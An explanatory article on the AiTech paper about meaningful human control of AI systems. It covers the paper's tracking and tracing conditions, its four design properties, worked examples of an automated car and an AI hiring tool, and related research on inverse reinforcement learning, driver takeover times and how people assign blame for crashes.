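# "Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development": the AiTech paper, its four properties and their reception

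## Why the paper was written and how its authors worked

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over an autonomous system to be morally responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers now apply it to cars, surgical robots and software that screens job applicants. Although the requirement is easy to agree with, it is hard to build a system that meets it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) tried to make the requirement usable by naming four properties that a design team can work towards. All thirteen authors belonged to AiTech, a research programme at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands.

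### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and no one can properly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an autonomous weapon. Its programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. If the weapon then kills civilians, neither group both understood it and accepted responsibility for its behaviour. A court could still convict a commander, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that blame without matching control is unfair and may also be difficult to enforce.

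Not everyone uses the term "responsibility gap" this strictly. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible, but Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, require only that responsibility be inherently difficult to attribute. By their definition, an accident with too many plausible culprits counts as a gap even if one of them is really responsible.

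Societies have found acceptable ways to assign responsibility in medicine and aviation, which also involve complicated technology and many people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that these arrangements carry over to AI. A system that learns can behave in ways nobody predicted, and even its programmer may be unable to explain a decision. It also affects people who never chose to deal with it, such as a pedestrian beside an automated car. Because it runs with little supervision, people may discover the harm only afterwards.

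### From weapons to civilian AI

Abbink and colleagues credit the British organisation Article 36 with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence. From 2013 it circulated reports and policy papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was important to the argument because a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, is present and causes the shot but has hardly any meaningful control over it.

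Many states quickly took to the formula, but they had not taken to the call for a pre-emptive ban. The formula allowed some autonomy in weapons as long as people could control them, and diplomats could discuss it without technical training or reopening the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. This probably also explains part of its vagueness, since a phrase that many governments can accept without defining their terms gives engineers little guidance.

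Little of the reasoning is specific to weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. By 2022 researchers had applied the idea to automated cars, truck platoons, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and the moderation of social media. More human control is not always better, however. Abbink and colleagues give the case of drunk driving, a danger that a self-driving car would remove. The kind of control people keep is what matters, and critics had complained that nobody had defined it properly, that the debate left out how organisations actually operate, and that it gave designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set out to address the lack of guidance.

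### Tracking and tracing

The paper builds on a theory of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both at TU Delft, had already developed from the philosophy of free will. They took the idea of guidance control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It requires that the process leading a person to act responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees a stranger in trouble outside may recognise the reason to help but be unable to act on it, because they cannot leave the house. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act, so they apply both requirements to the people and the machine together. This gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

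The tracking condition requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant people's moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain it with a thermometer. The mercury column tracks temperature, so it rises and falls with the temperature of the room but does not move when only the humidity changes. The behaviour of a system under meaningful human control should likewise change when the relevant moral reasons change.

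The comparison goes back to the 2018 theory, which takes the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Nozick's test concerns what *would* happen if things were different, so a good record is not enough to pass it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on new pictures. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An autonomous system has to pass this kind of test for both the facts of its surroundings and the reasons of the people behind it.

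Tracking does not guarantee decent behaviour. To carry out an unlawful attack, a commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon then tracks the commander's bad reasons, and the commander is plainly culpable. On this theory, the attack is under meaningful human control.

The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour traces back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands it morally and technically. If the mercury moved at random, or if the person looking at it did not know that mercury expands with heat, nobody would have the required understanding. A supervisor of an automated vehicle who does not know the traffic rules also lacks it. Moral understanding here means realising that others may legitimately react to you because of what the system does. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. The weapon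 example fails this requirement because the two kinds are split between the programmers and the commanders.

That person need not be at the controls when the harm happens. A driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for a crash because they were sober when they chose to drink. Similarly, an operator's failure can trace back to a designer who did not understand the system. *Human control of artificial intelligence*, an article in TU Delft's news outlet Delta, describes tracking as knowing what the user wants and tracing as working out afterwards what happened. Both descriptions are too narrow, because the relevant reasons may belong to a legislator or a designer, and tracing also requires that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm beforehand.

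The 2018 theory deliberately leaves open whose reasons are relevant, requiring only that they be human. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A philosopher can reasonably stop there, since the choice is a moral one that depends on the setting, but an engineer needs a more specific answer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list what remains to be settled: how to define the relevant person in a given circumstance, how an AI system should recognise a moral reason, and whether every such system then has to be morally sensitive. Tracing raises another difficulty, because either the machine must detect whether its user understands it, or somebody must write protocols that specify who has to understand what, and when. The thermometer comparison doesn't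 help with these problems, since mercury reacts to heat by itself and no comparable instrument exists for moral reasons.

### AiTech and the thirteen authors

TU Delft's *Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control* (2024) dates the launch of AiTech to 2018. According to Delta, the university's rector had asked Inald Lagendijk, a computer scientist, and Jeroen van den Hoven, co-author of the 2018 theory, how Delft might contribute to a national research programme on the digital society. They toured the campus and found AI in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. Their colleagues were enthusiastic, but when pressed, most were not entirely sure how the AI worked or what an error in its input would do.

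AiTech received €2 million, half from the university's executive board and half from the faculties, to employ eight postdoctoral researchers for two years, each splitting their time between two faculties. They were to draw up criteria for human control in a particular case, quantify it and end with a technical application. Lagendijk told Delta he would be delighted with four or five examples of meaningful human control that were more clearly defined and built into technical systems. The paper on the four properties is general rather than focused on a particular case, and it does not quantify human control or present a technical application.

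The thirteen authors describe their backgrounds as engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design. Five worked in the faculty of electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science, three in mechanical engineering, two in industrial design and two in technology, policy and management. The thirteenth, Deborah Forster, lists only AiTech as her affiliation. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Maria Luce Lupetti, Evgeni Aizenberg, Niek Beckers and Arkady Zgonnikov share first authorship. The authors include van den Hoven, who wrote the 2018 theory with Filippo Santoni de Sio, and they thank Santoni de Sio for comments on an earlier version. Since both of the theory's authors were involved, the paper should be read as an extension of the theory and not as an independent test of whether tracking and tracing are the right conditions.

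The authors first posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2021, under the title "Meaningful human control over AI systems: beyond talking the talk". The journal *AI and Ethics* received a manuscript on 7 January 2022, accepted it on 15 April and published it online on 18 May under its present title. The paper is in the journal's 2023 volume, so some people cite it as 2022 and others as 2023. AiTech's page for the paper, TU Delft's *Project 6*, has an abstract with wording from the first draft, which presents four properties that systems "must have" to be under meaningful human control. The published abstract softens this by dropping "must", and adds that the authors found the properties through abductive thinking. The body of the paper still treats the properties as necessary.

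### From two conditions to four properties

In design, abductive thinking means reasoning back from a desired result to something that might bring it about. The authors followed an account by the design theorist Kees Dorst, who separates the thing a designer makes, the principle by which it works, and the value it should deliver. They knew the value, meaningful human control, and the working principle, tracking and tracing, but not the thing to be made. They then brainstormed strategic and engineering solutions that might satisfy both conditions, sorted the ideas into themes and condensed the themes into properties. They place these properties between the "what" and the "how", more definite than a philosophical condition but less so than a specification.

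The authors did not base the four properties on a user study or a built system. They also do not report how many ideas they began with, which ones they discarded or how they settled disagreements, so a reader cannot tell why there are four properties and not three or six. This is fairly normal for conceptual work, but it means that the case for each property rests on the authors' arguments for it.

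Two of their terms need fixing first. A human-AI system is the people and the AI that interact during operation, taken together as one system. An AI agent is the algorithmic part of it, and not specifically the kind of agent that people now build from language models. The four properties are:

1. The human-AI system has an explicit moral operational design domain (moral ODD), which sets out where and how it ought to operate as well as where it can, and the AI agent keeps within it.
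2. The people and the AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context.
3. The relevant people and AI agents have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that the people can act upon their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the actions of the AI agents to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

### The two scenarios

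The authors illustrate the properties throughout with two examples, an automated car and a hiring system. They chose these because they differ. The car is a physical machine that may leave a person only seconds to react, while the hiring system is software, works without that time pressure and involves other kinds of people.

The car keeps its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead, detects and responds to objects and events on the road, and interacts with pedestrians and other vehicles. Under normal circumstances it can complete a whole trip without the driver's intervention, which the manufacturer emphasises in its marketing. But the driver must supervise it constantly. The driver may let go of the steering wheel but must stay alert and be able to take over when the car shows a visual message and sounds a loud signal. The car does not monitor whether the driver is alert. Its software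 for recognising objects and predicting behaviour uses machine learning, trained on data from the developers' extensive tests on public roads.

The authors call this car "conditionally automated", but the label does not fit. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. In SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), Level 2 is partial driving automation and Level 3 is conditional driving automation. According to PAVE's handout on these levels, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), up to Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is driving and must constantly supervise. At Level 3 that person is not driving while the feature is engaged, but must drive when the feature requests it. A car whose driver has to supervise it at all times therefore belongs at Level 2, even though the whole trips and the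 takeover requests sound like Level 3.

The driver's actual conduct doesn't affect the SAE level, which depends on the role the design gives each party. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Anyone who took the word "conditionally" at face value would therefore get the driver's duty wrong, and the scenario is about that duty. The description is still useful, because a responsibility gap could plausibly open when a car that seems to need no driver is marketed on that basis to someone who must always watch the road.

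In the hiring scenario, applicants record video answers to the employer's prewritten questions. An AI agent scores their suitability by correlating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. To fit it to the employer's preferences, its developers trained it on video interviews with current employees and their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a passing score, and the system automatically lists who goes through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of how the system arrived at them.

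The employer uses the system partly to save money, because the old first round took a lot of time and required extra screening staff. The employer also wants a more diverse workforce and believes that an AI is less prone to discriminate than a human screener. But the AI learns from the people the company has already hired and the ratings it gave them, so it may well come to prefer applicants who look and sound like those people.

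## Setting a system's moral limits and aligning how people and AI understand it

Before a system can meet the tracking condition, somebody has to work out whose moral reasons are relevant, what those reasons are and when they apply. Under Property 1, designers write the answers into the system's operational design domain (ODD), a concept that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took from the car industry.

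### From "can" to "ought"

An ODD sets out the conditions in which engineers designed an automated system to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers restrictions of environment, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues sort the conditions into material elements, such as road structure, obstacles and weather, and relational elements, such as how the car interacts with its driver and with pedestrians. The human driver is responsible outside the ODD and, in their scenario, also has to supervise the car inside it.

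Work on ODDs has concentrated on technical limits and ways to extend them. The moral ODD adds the question of whether a car that can handle a certain street ought to drive there. The paper explains the difference with a hammer. A person can injure somebody with a hammer but ought to use it to drive in nails. The proper use is common sense in this case, and the user is responsible for any injury unless a fault in the hammer made its head come loose.

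A car serves several purposes at once, so common sense gives less help. The authors list avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and these reasons can conflict. Someone who has stopped driving at night because of poor eyesight would gain a lot from an automated car after dark. But the car in the scenario needs a driver who can watch the road, and this person can no longer do that well. A moral ODD might therefore rule out a trip that the technical ODD allows.

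David Abbink, one of the thirteen authors, gives a narrower account of the moral ODD in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). In his account, it defines the situations in which people have to step in, and therefore who is responsible when. For example, a car may drive itself on the motorway, but the driver has to take over if a motorcyclist suddenly crosses in front of it. The paper's version also covers how the car should treat others when nobody needs to take over, and whether it should be on that road at all.

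The ordinary ODD has since spread beyond driving, as the authors hoped. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes it for assessing the risks of AI systems in general, and *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) treats defining the ODD as one of two main steps towards a responsible system. The 2025 framework includes compliance with regulations in the domain, which brings in some of the "ought", though the law leaves open much of what pedestrians or job applicants care about.

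### Collecting reasons and settling conflicts

The work begins with an ontological model, a structured description of the kinds of things in a setting and the relations between them. Software developers already make such models for programs that adapt to their surroundings. Even the physical part of the model is hard to make for driving, because nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points this out, and says testers therefore try to cover the essential situations. The car industry often sorts situations into tree-shaped classifications, which the same paper considers too simple for a complex operational design domain.

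In the hiring scenario, the model would contain the applicants, the employer, the developers, the interview questions, the recordings and the passing score. It should also contain the current employees. They aren't applying, so they are easy to overlook, but the AI learned from their interviews and performance evaluations.

Designers then have to find out which moral reasons matter to these people. The paper suggests reviewing literature and past cases, holding interviews and workshops, and then having researchers label the answers by the values they express, perhaps with language-processing software. A literature review can show an employer which forms of discrimination occurred elsewhere, but not what its own applicants object to. Interviews can reveal those objections if someone invites the applicants, including those the system would reject.

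The authors expect employers' reasons to include reducing discrimination and attracting more applicants. For applicants, they name autonomy over self-representation, meaning control over how one presents oneself to others. These reasons conflict in the recorded interview. Scoring everyone by the same procedure might remove some of a human screener's prejudices, if the procedure is itself fair. But an applicant talking to a camera cannot notice and correct a misunderstanding as they could in person.

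The paper calls for an "inclusive specification and careful communication of the moral ODD" to address such tensions. It offers no procedure for deciding whose reason prevails, and more research on people's values would not supply one. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) argues that social science can clarify which values are at stake and for whom, but cannot by itself determine which should govern a system. If a workshop found that most applicants would accept automated scoring, someone would still have to decide whether majority acceptance is enough.

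Designers can at least identify conflicts early, and the methods for doing so have become more concrete since 2022. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) start with cautious guesses about what people value. Developers model each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions, then use a computer to search for situations where the goals conflict. They show these situations to the people concerned, correct the model and repeat. In their example, cyclists feel intimidated by automated cars that pass at a legal distance. Showing them the scene in different light and on different road surfaces could reveal that splashing water or noise also bothers them. The procedure would probably also work for hiring. Developers could play applicants and recruiters an answer in which a long pause lowers the score for conscientiousness,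 and ask both groups whether it should.

### Holding the AI to the limits

Once the moral ODD exists, the AI has to stay inside it. Most of the methods in the paper come from vehicles and aircraft, and they work best on things a sensor can measure.

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a vehicle may not cross. It can keep an automated car out of the street in front of a school, but it does not affect how the car behaves around pedestrians elsewhere. Risk-based path planning gives finer control. It can, for example, route a drone over a populated area so that the risk to people below stays low. Someone has to estimate those risks numerically first, and the software does not determine whether the flight is worth any risk.

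Envelope protection in an aircraft stops the pilot from giving commands that would take the plane outside its operating boundaries. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think designers could extend the idea to relations between people and AI, including AI without a physical body. Designers could, for instance, prevent an automated car from passing a cyclist at less than a set distance. How well the limit worked would depend on the quantity it restricted, since a car that keeps its distance may still soak the cyclist.

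Moral constraints are the hardest to enforce, and the paper suggests enforcing them with probabilistic guarantees on the system's outcomes. Designers express an unwanted outcome as a number and cap the probability that it exceeds a set limit. For example, an employer might require 95% confidence that the pass rates of men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. This would address the aim of reducing discrimination more directly than a geofence or an envelope could. However, it does not settle whether equal pass rates are the right measure of fairness, and the guarantee may fail if future applicants differ from the people in the data. The authors warn that such approaches might not hold in real-world applications.

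The other methods could also be applied to hiring. The employer could limit the AI to certain vacancies, much as a geofence limits where a car can drive. It could also forbid the AI to use facial expressions, or to reject applicants before a recruiter has watched their recordings. These limits would protect applicants from some misreadings but would not give them control over how they present themselves. The employer would have to change the process to do that, perhaps by showing applicants how the AI interpreted an answer and letting them correct it.

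### Keeping within limits that are blurred

Property 1 requires the AI to keep within an explicit moral operational design domain (ODD). Yet the authors write that the boundaries of this domain will remain blurred, because morally relevant elements cannot be quantified and people disagree about them. An engineer could fairly object that if nobody can state a limit, a machine cannot keep to it and nobody can check whether it has.

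They reply that people have to judge whether an AI keeps to its moral ODD by looking at how the AI, its users and their social, physical and legal surroundings interact, and that the check was never meant to be a yes-or-no test. People should know that the limits are blurred, and people, not the AI, should decide if and when the system may deviate from them. They may also decide that using the AI is unacceptable in certain contexts.

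This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the property less of an engineering requirement than its wording suggests. The reply is also more convincing for hiring than for driving. A recruiter can spend an afternoon considering whether a score is unfair, whereas a driver may have only seconds, so people have to make most of the judgements about the car before anyone drives it. The option of not using the AI is valuable because people can make that decision early and without time pressure. But the employer, who saves money with the system, would normally make it, and the paper doesn't say who could overrule a bad decision.

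Abbink acknowledged in the 2023 interview that researchers had not yet translated the four properties into practical system design. Rakow and colleagues have since developed a similar idea in more detail, the value-aligned operational design domain. They rank the values only loosely but set sharp limits on the machine's permission to choose between them. In their example, a car on a motorway may freely trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic, and the driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the trip will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control to the driver.

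An engineer could test limits like these, but they are still imprecise, because Rakow and colleagues leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One option they suggest is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. This is easy to measure, but it would allow the car to ignore the environment on the stretches where it matters most. Their work is still a formal model and a proposed architecture, and they report no trial in a car.

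### What people and AI need to know about each other

For people to judge when a system should leave its limits, they need to understand what it is doing, and the AI needs a workable picture of them. Property 2 therefore requires shared representations, by which the authors mean mutually compatible ones. A representation, or mental model, allows a person or a machine to describe, explain and predict how the system behaves and to choose an action.

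The people and the AI need compatible representations of the task, who does what, the desired outcome, the surroundings, and each other's abilities and limits. The AI has to allow for people's physical and mental limits, and people have to know where the AI fails, or they will rely on it too much. The representations should also include the moral reasons from the moral ODD, and both sides must be able to update the representations when those reasons change. The representations don't have to be identical. For example, a driver needs to know that the software may miss a lorry, but not how it recognises one.

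When the representations are incompatible, a car can end up with nobody in control. The driver believes the car is in control, while the car's software has registered the driver as in control. The car in the scenario does not monitor its driver, so if the software treats the takeover signal as a completed handover, it cannot detect that the driver missed the signal. Better road sensors would not help, because the software's error is about the driver.

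To decide who needs to know what, the authors recommend co-active design, a method for designing joint work in which people and machines depend on each other. It gives guidance on observability (each side can see the relevant state of the other), predictability (each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them), and what the two sides must communicate and when. In the handover, observability would call for a display that always shows who has control and a sensor that registers whether the driver has taken over, while predictability would call for a warning that always means the same thing.

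Designers also have to choose how much detail about people the system should represent. To interact with a pedestrian, a car may need only the person's position and path, or it may also need their height, age, goals and intentions. More detail could help the car predict that a child will run after a ball, but it also means making more guesses about strangers who never agreed to this. The choice therefore depends on the moral ODD as well as what the software can do.

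People can learn about the AI explicitly, through training and messages, or implicitly, through its design and behaviour. The paper mentions "glass-box" designs, which make an AI's decision-making easier for its operator to follow, and ecological interface design, which uses knowledge of how people process information to present complex data clearly. An AI can also test what people have understood. For example, a car might edge sideways before changing lanes to see whether the driver behind makes room. Abbink advises development teams to set aside time to talk about everyone's mental models, because this doesn't happen automatically.

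### Inferring goals from behaviour

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind an AI's picture of people. Designers can build in models of human behaviour that researchers have tested, or add explicit symbolic knowledge to what the AI has learned from data. The paper also discusses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, and learns to behave in ways that earn a high score. In IRL, the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. In cooperative IRL, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but at first only the person knows what it is.

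The authors think IRL is probably not sufficient, because human planning deviates systematically from the rationality that the method assumes. They cite *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which contains a stronger result. That paper represents a person as a reward function *R* (what the person wants) and a planner *p* (which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias). An observer sees only the resulting behaviour *π*, where *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

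A driver who always follows the car ahead too closely may want to arrive early and be planning well, or may want a safe distance and be misjudging it. The same driving also fits someone who wants a collision and is consistently bad at causing one. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. If *p* and *R* describe a person reasonably, reversing both gives the same behaviour and the opposite goals, at about the same complexity. Other absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, are simpler than the reasonable one. To rule these out, somebody has to add normative assumptions about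 what counts as a mistake, because observation alone cannot supply them. So an AI that infers people's moral reasons from their behaviour relies on somebody's view of which behaviour was a mistake. It would make sense to write that view into the moral ODD, where others can dispute it.

Later theory has confirmed the limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that IRL cannot realistically avoid ambiguity or wrong models of human behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by giving special weight to cases that a learned reward function gets wrong. IRL is still widely used. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review its role in language models, where developers build reward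 models from human data.

Cooperative IRL, now usually called an assistance game, has advanced further. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures they had in mind. When a player broke a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

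The experiment also supports the AiTech paper's advice to validate models of people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of how players behave. On a measure of prediction error for people playing alone, two models that assumed nearly optimal play scored 12.2 and 6.9, while those that drew on recordings of real players scored about 2. Still, building a Minecraft house is the sort of narrow task in which one would expect IRL to do well, because each player had a definite house to build and nobody disputed what it should look like.

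People can also make their goals easier to infer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study tasks in which several actions serve the person's purpose equally well. Standard inference from behaviour is limited in these tasks because it treats those actions as equivalent. If the person deliberately picks the action that reveals the goal, and the robot interprets it as a deliberate signal, a single step can be enough. They prove this for one class of assistance games and demonstrate it with a simple block-building task, both much simpler than driving in traffic. The result supports the AiTech paper's view that shared representations depend on communication as well as observation.

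### Three meanings of "competence"

In the hiring scenario, the employer, the applicant and the AI have different representations of competence. The employer may use "creative" to describe people who find low-cost fixes for awkward problems. The applicant may take it to mean having original ideas, and talk about those. For the AI, creativity is a score based on patterns learned from current employees. The difference could go unnoticed throughout the selection, since nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

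Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that the meanings of soft skills such as teamwork and creativity are fluid, context-dependent and contestable. They want job seekers, employers and the AI to use the same job-specific meaning of competence. At present applicants have to guess what that meaning is. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports on research with more than 13,000 participants, in which candidates who believed an algorithm was judging them tended to stress their analytical strengths and hold back empathy and creativity. An employer who uses AI to find creative people may see less creativity, because applicants expect a machine not to value it.

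More training data would not remove the mismatch, because past evaluations record whom managers rated highly, and part of the dispute is whether those ratings captured competence. Recruiters and applicants could instead agree on concrete examples of good teamwork before anyone trains a model, and the employer could tell applicants what the AI scores. This may not work for every trait. If good teamwork in a job depends on what colleagues work out among themselves, a fixed score will misrepresent it however carefully the developers tune it. The employer would then do better to leave teamwork outside the AI's moral ODD and ask applicants about it in conversation.

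## Giving people real control and linking the AI's actions to their decisions

Leaving teamwork to be judged in a conversation helps applicants only if the recruiter can still change the result. Property 3 concerns that power. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that when a human-AI system leaves its moral ODD, the people in it must be able to bring it back by correcting the AI, giving it a new goal or taking over part of its task. They should not be there merely to take the blame.

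### Ability, authority and responsibility

The paper takes its rule from a 2012 article by Flemisch and colleagues on how people and machines can share control. An agent's ability to control something should be at least as great as its authority over it, and its authority at least as great as its responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability means noticing what is happening, working out what to do and doing it properly. It also depends on having the tools and time to act. A driver cannot direct a car that has no steering wheel, and an employer who receives the AI's assessments only after the selection has finished cannot control it. Authority is what an agent may control. The driver may brake, steer and take over at any time, while the employer sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. Responsibility is what a person has to answer for.

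An AI agent can have ability and authority, but the authors say only people can bear responsibility. They don't argue for this, though it is hard to see what else they could say within their theory. A car cannot answer for a crash, and calling it responsible would only rename the responsibility gap. So whatever the system can and may do has to trace back to the responsibilities of engineers, designers, operators, users or managers.

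The rule limits how much responsibility each person can carry, but a system in which nobody was responsible for anything would still satisfy it. If automation reduces a driver's ability, the rule reduces the driver's share of responsibility, and somebody else has to take up the rest. According to the paper, whoever exerts more control carries more responsibility. When software exerts the control, the people who built it or put it on the road have to carry that responsibility.

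The practical part of the paper reverses the rule's first relation when it says that "authority should not be smaller than ability". Taken literally, this would mean that software able to reject applicants by itself must have permission to do so. In the same sentence, the paper recommends checking whether the abilities of people and AI are consistent with the authority that the design gives them, which makes sense under the original rule. The reversal therefore seems to be a slip, and designers should use the version above.

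### Why final authority is not enough

A driver may have final authority over an automated car but be unable to exercise it. Someone who only watches the car drive can lose track of what is happening on the road, and their driving skills may decline from too little practice. Similarly, a manager who approves the AI's list of applicants without assessing any of them has the authority to reject the list but no basis for doing so.

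Of the things that make up a person's ability to control a system, time is the easiest to measure. Suppose an automated car travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, warns its driver two seconds before it would hit a stationary lorry. The lorry is then 56 metres away. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. In that time the car would travel 76 metres, 20 metres more than the distance to the lorry, so it would crash before the driver began to brake or steer.

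The car in the scenario is Level 2, where the average takeover time was shorter, at 2.14 seconds, but that driver would still be about 4 metres too late. People holding a device such as a phone took 3.61 seconds on average, in which time the car would travel 100 metres. Takeover time ends when the driver first does something, so it doesn't include the time needed to stop. Hard braking from 100 km/h on a dry road takes roughly another 50 metres, so a driver with the overall average time would need the warning about four and a half seconds before reaching the lorry.

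Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define the "takeover buffer" as the available time minus the takeover time. In the example, the buffer is about minus 0.7 seconds. They warn that simulator results may not carry over to real cars. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the takeover time averaged only 1.14 seconds. A driver that quick would have 24 metres left before the lorry, enough to start braking but not to stop.

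An earlier warning would help, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, one of which considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, while another considered 10 seconds adequate. At 100 km/h, the software would have to recognise the danger 194 metres ahead to give 7 seconds' warning, or 278 metres ahead to give 10. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time, so takeover times partly reflect how urgent the situation seems, as well as drivers' ability. The average takeover time is not a safe figure to design for, because some drivers take much longer than the rest.

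### Whom people blame for the crash

A driver who had little chance of reacting in time may still get the blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied whether people take the driver's ability into account when assigning blame. Four of the five authors had also worked on the paper about the four properties.

They recruited 250 people with driving licences online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car drives itself successfully for a long time, then encounters an unfamiliar situation and prompts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Robyn is paying full attention in one version and is distracted in the other four, briefly or for longer, either on purpose (looking for a podcast,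 reading the news) or by thoughts of dinner or a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were, all on 100-point scales.

Participants recognised that distraction makes a driver less able. The study's published equations imply an average ability rating of about 75 for the attentive Robyn and 41 for the distracted one. Participants still mostly blamed Robyn in every version. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was 65.4 points below Robyn's and the manufacturer's was 55.6 points below. Participants did not blame Robyn significantly more for deliberate distraction than for a wandering mind. The length of the distraction made no clear difference either, although the published wording describes the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds", which may have blurred the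 comparison.

Lower ability did not significantly reduce the blame. The estimated effect was 0.07 points of responsibility for each point of ability, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. Even at the top of that range, a driver rated 50 points less able would have received about 12 points less blame. The participants did not shift blame to the manufacturer either.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because it violates the balance between ability and responsibility. Many participants argued that the driver chose to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required, and failed to supervise it. This is a serious argument, since the tracing condition also allows responsibility to rest on an earlier choice, as it does for the drunk driver. However, people generally know how alcohol affects their driving but may not know that supervising a machine wears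 down their attention. Robyn may have accepted the duty without realising how hard it would be to fulfil.

The experimenters did not tell participants about the research on attention, so it is unclear whether knowing about it would have changed their judgments. Of the 250 participants, 201 never or rarely drove a partially automated car, so most had little experience to draw on. The full title says that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid" these crashes, but the stories don't establish this. They describe a distracted driver and an urgent request, and readers must judge whether Robyn could have avoided the crash.

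### Restoring the balance

When a person has authority over a system but too little ability to exercise it, the design team can improve that ability or ask less of the person. Practice seems to help. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took over about a second faster the second time, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in a second. Drivers also took over about 1.4 seconds faster when warnings used sound or vibration than when they were purely visual, though only a few studies tested this. The car in the scenario already has a loud signal, so its designers would have to find a different improvement.

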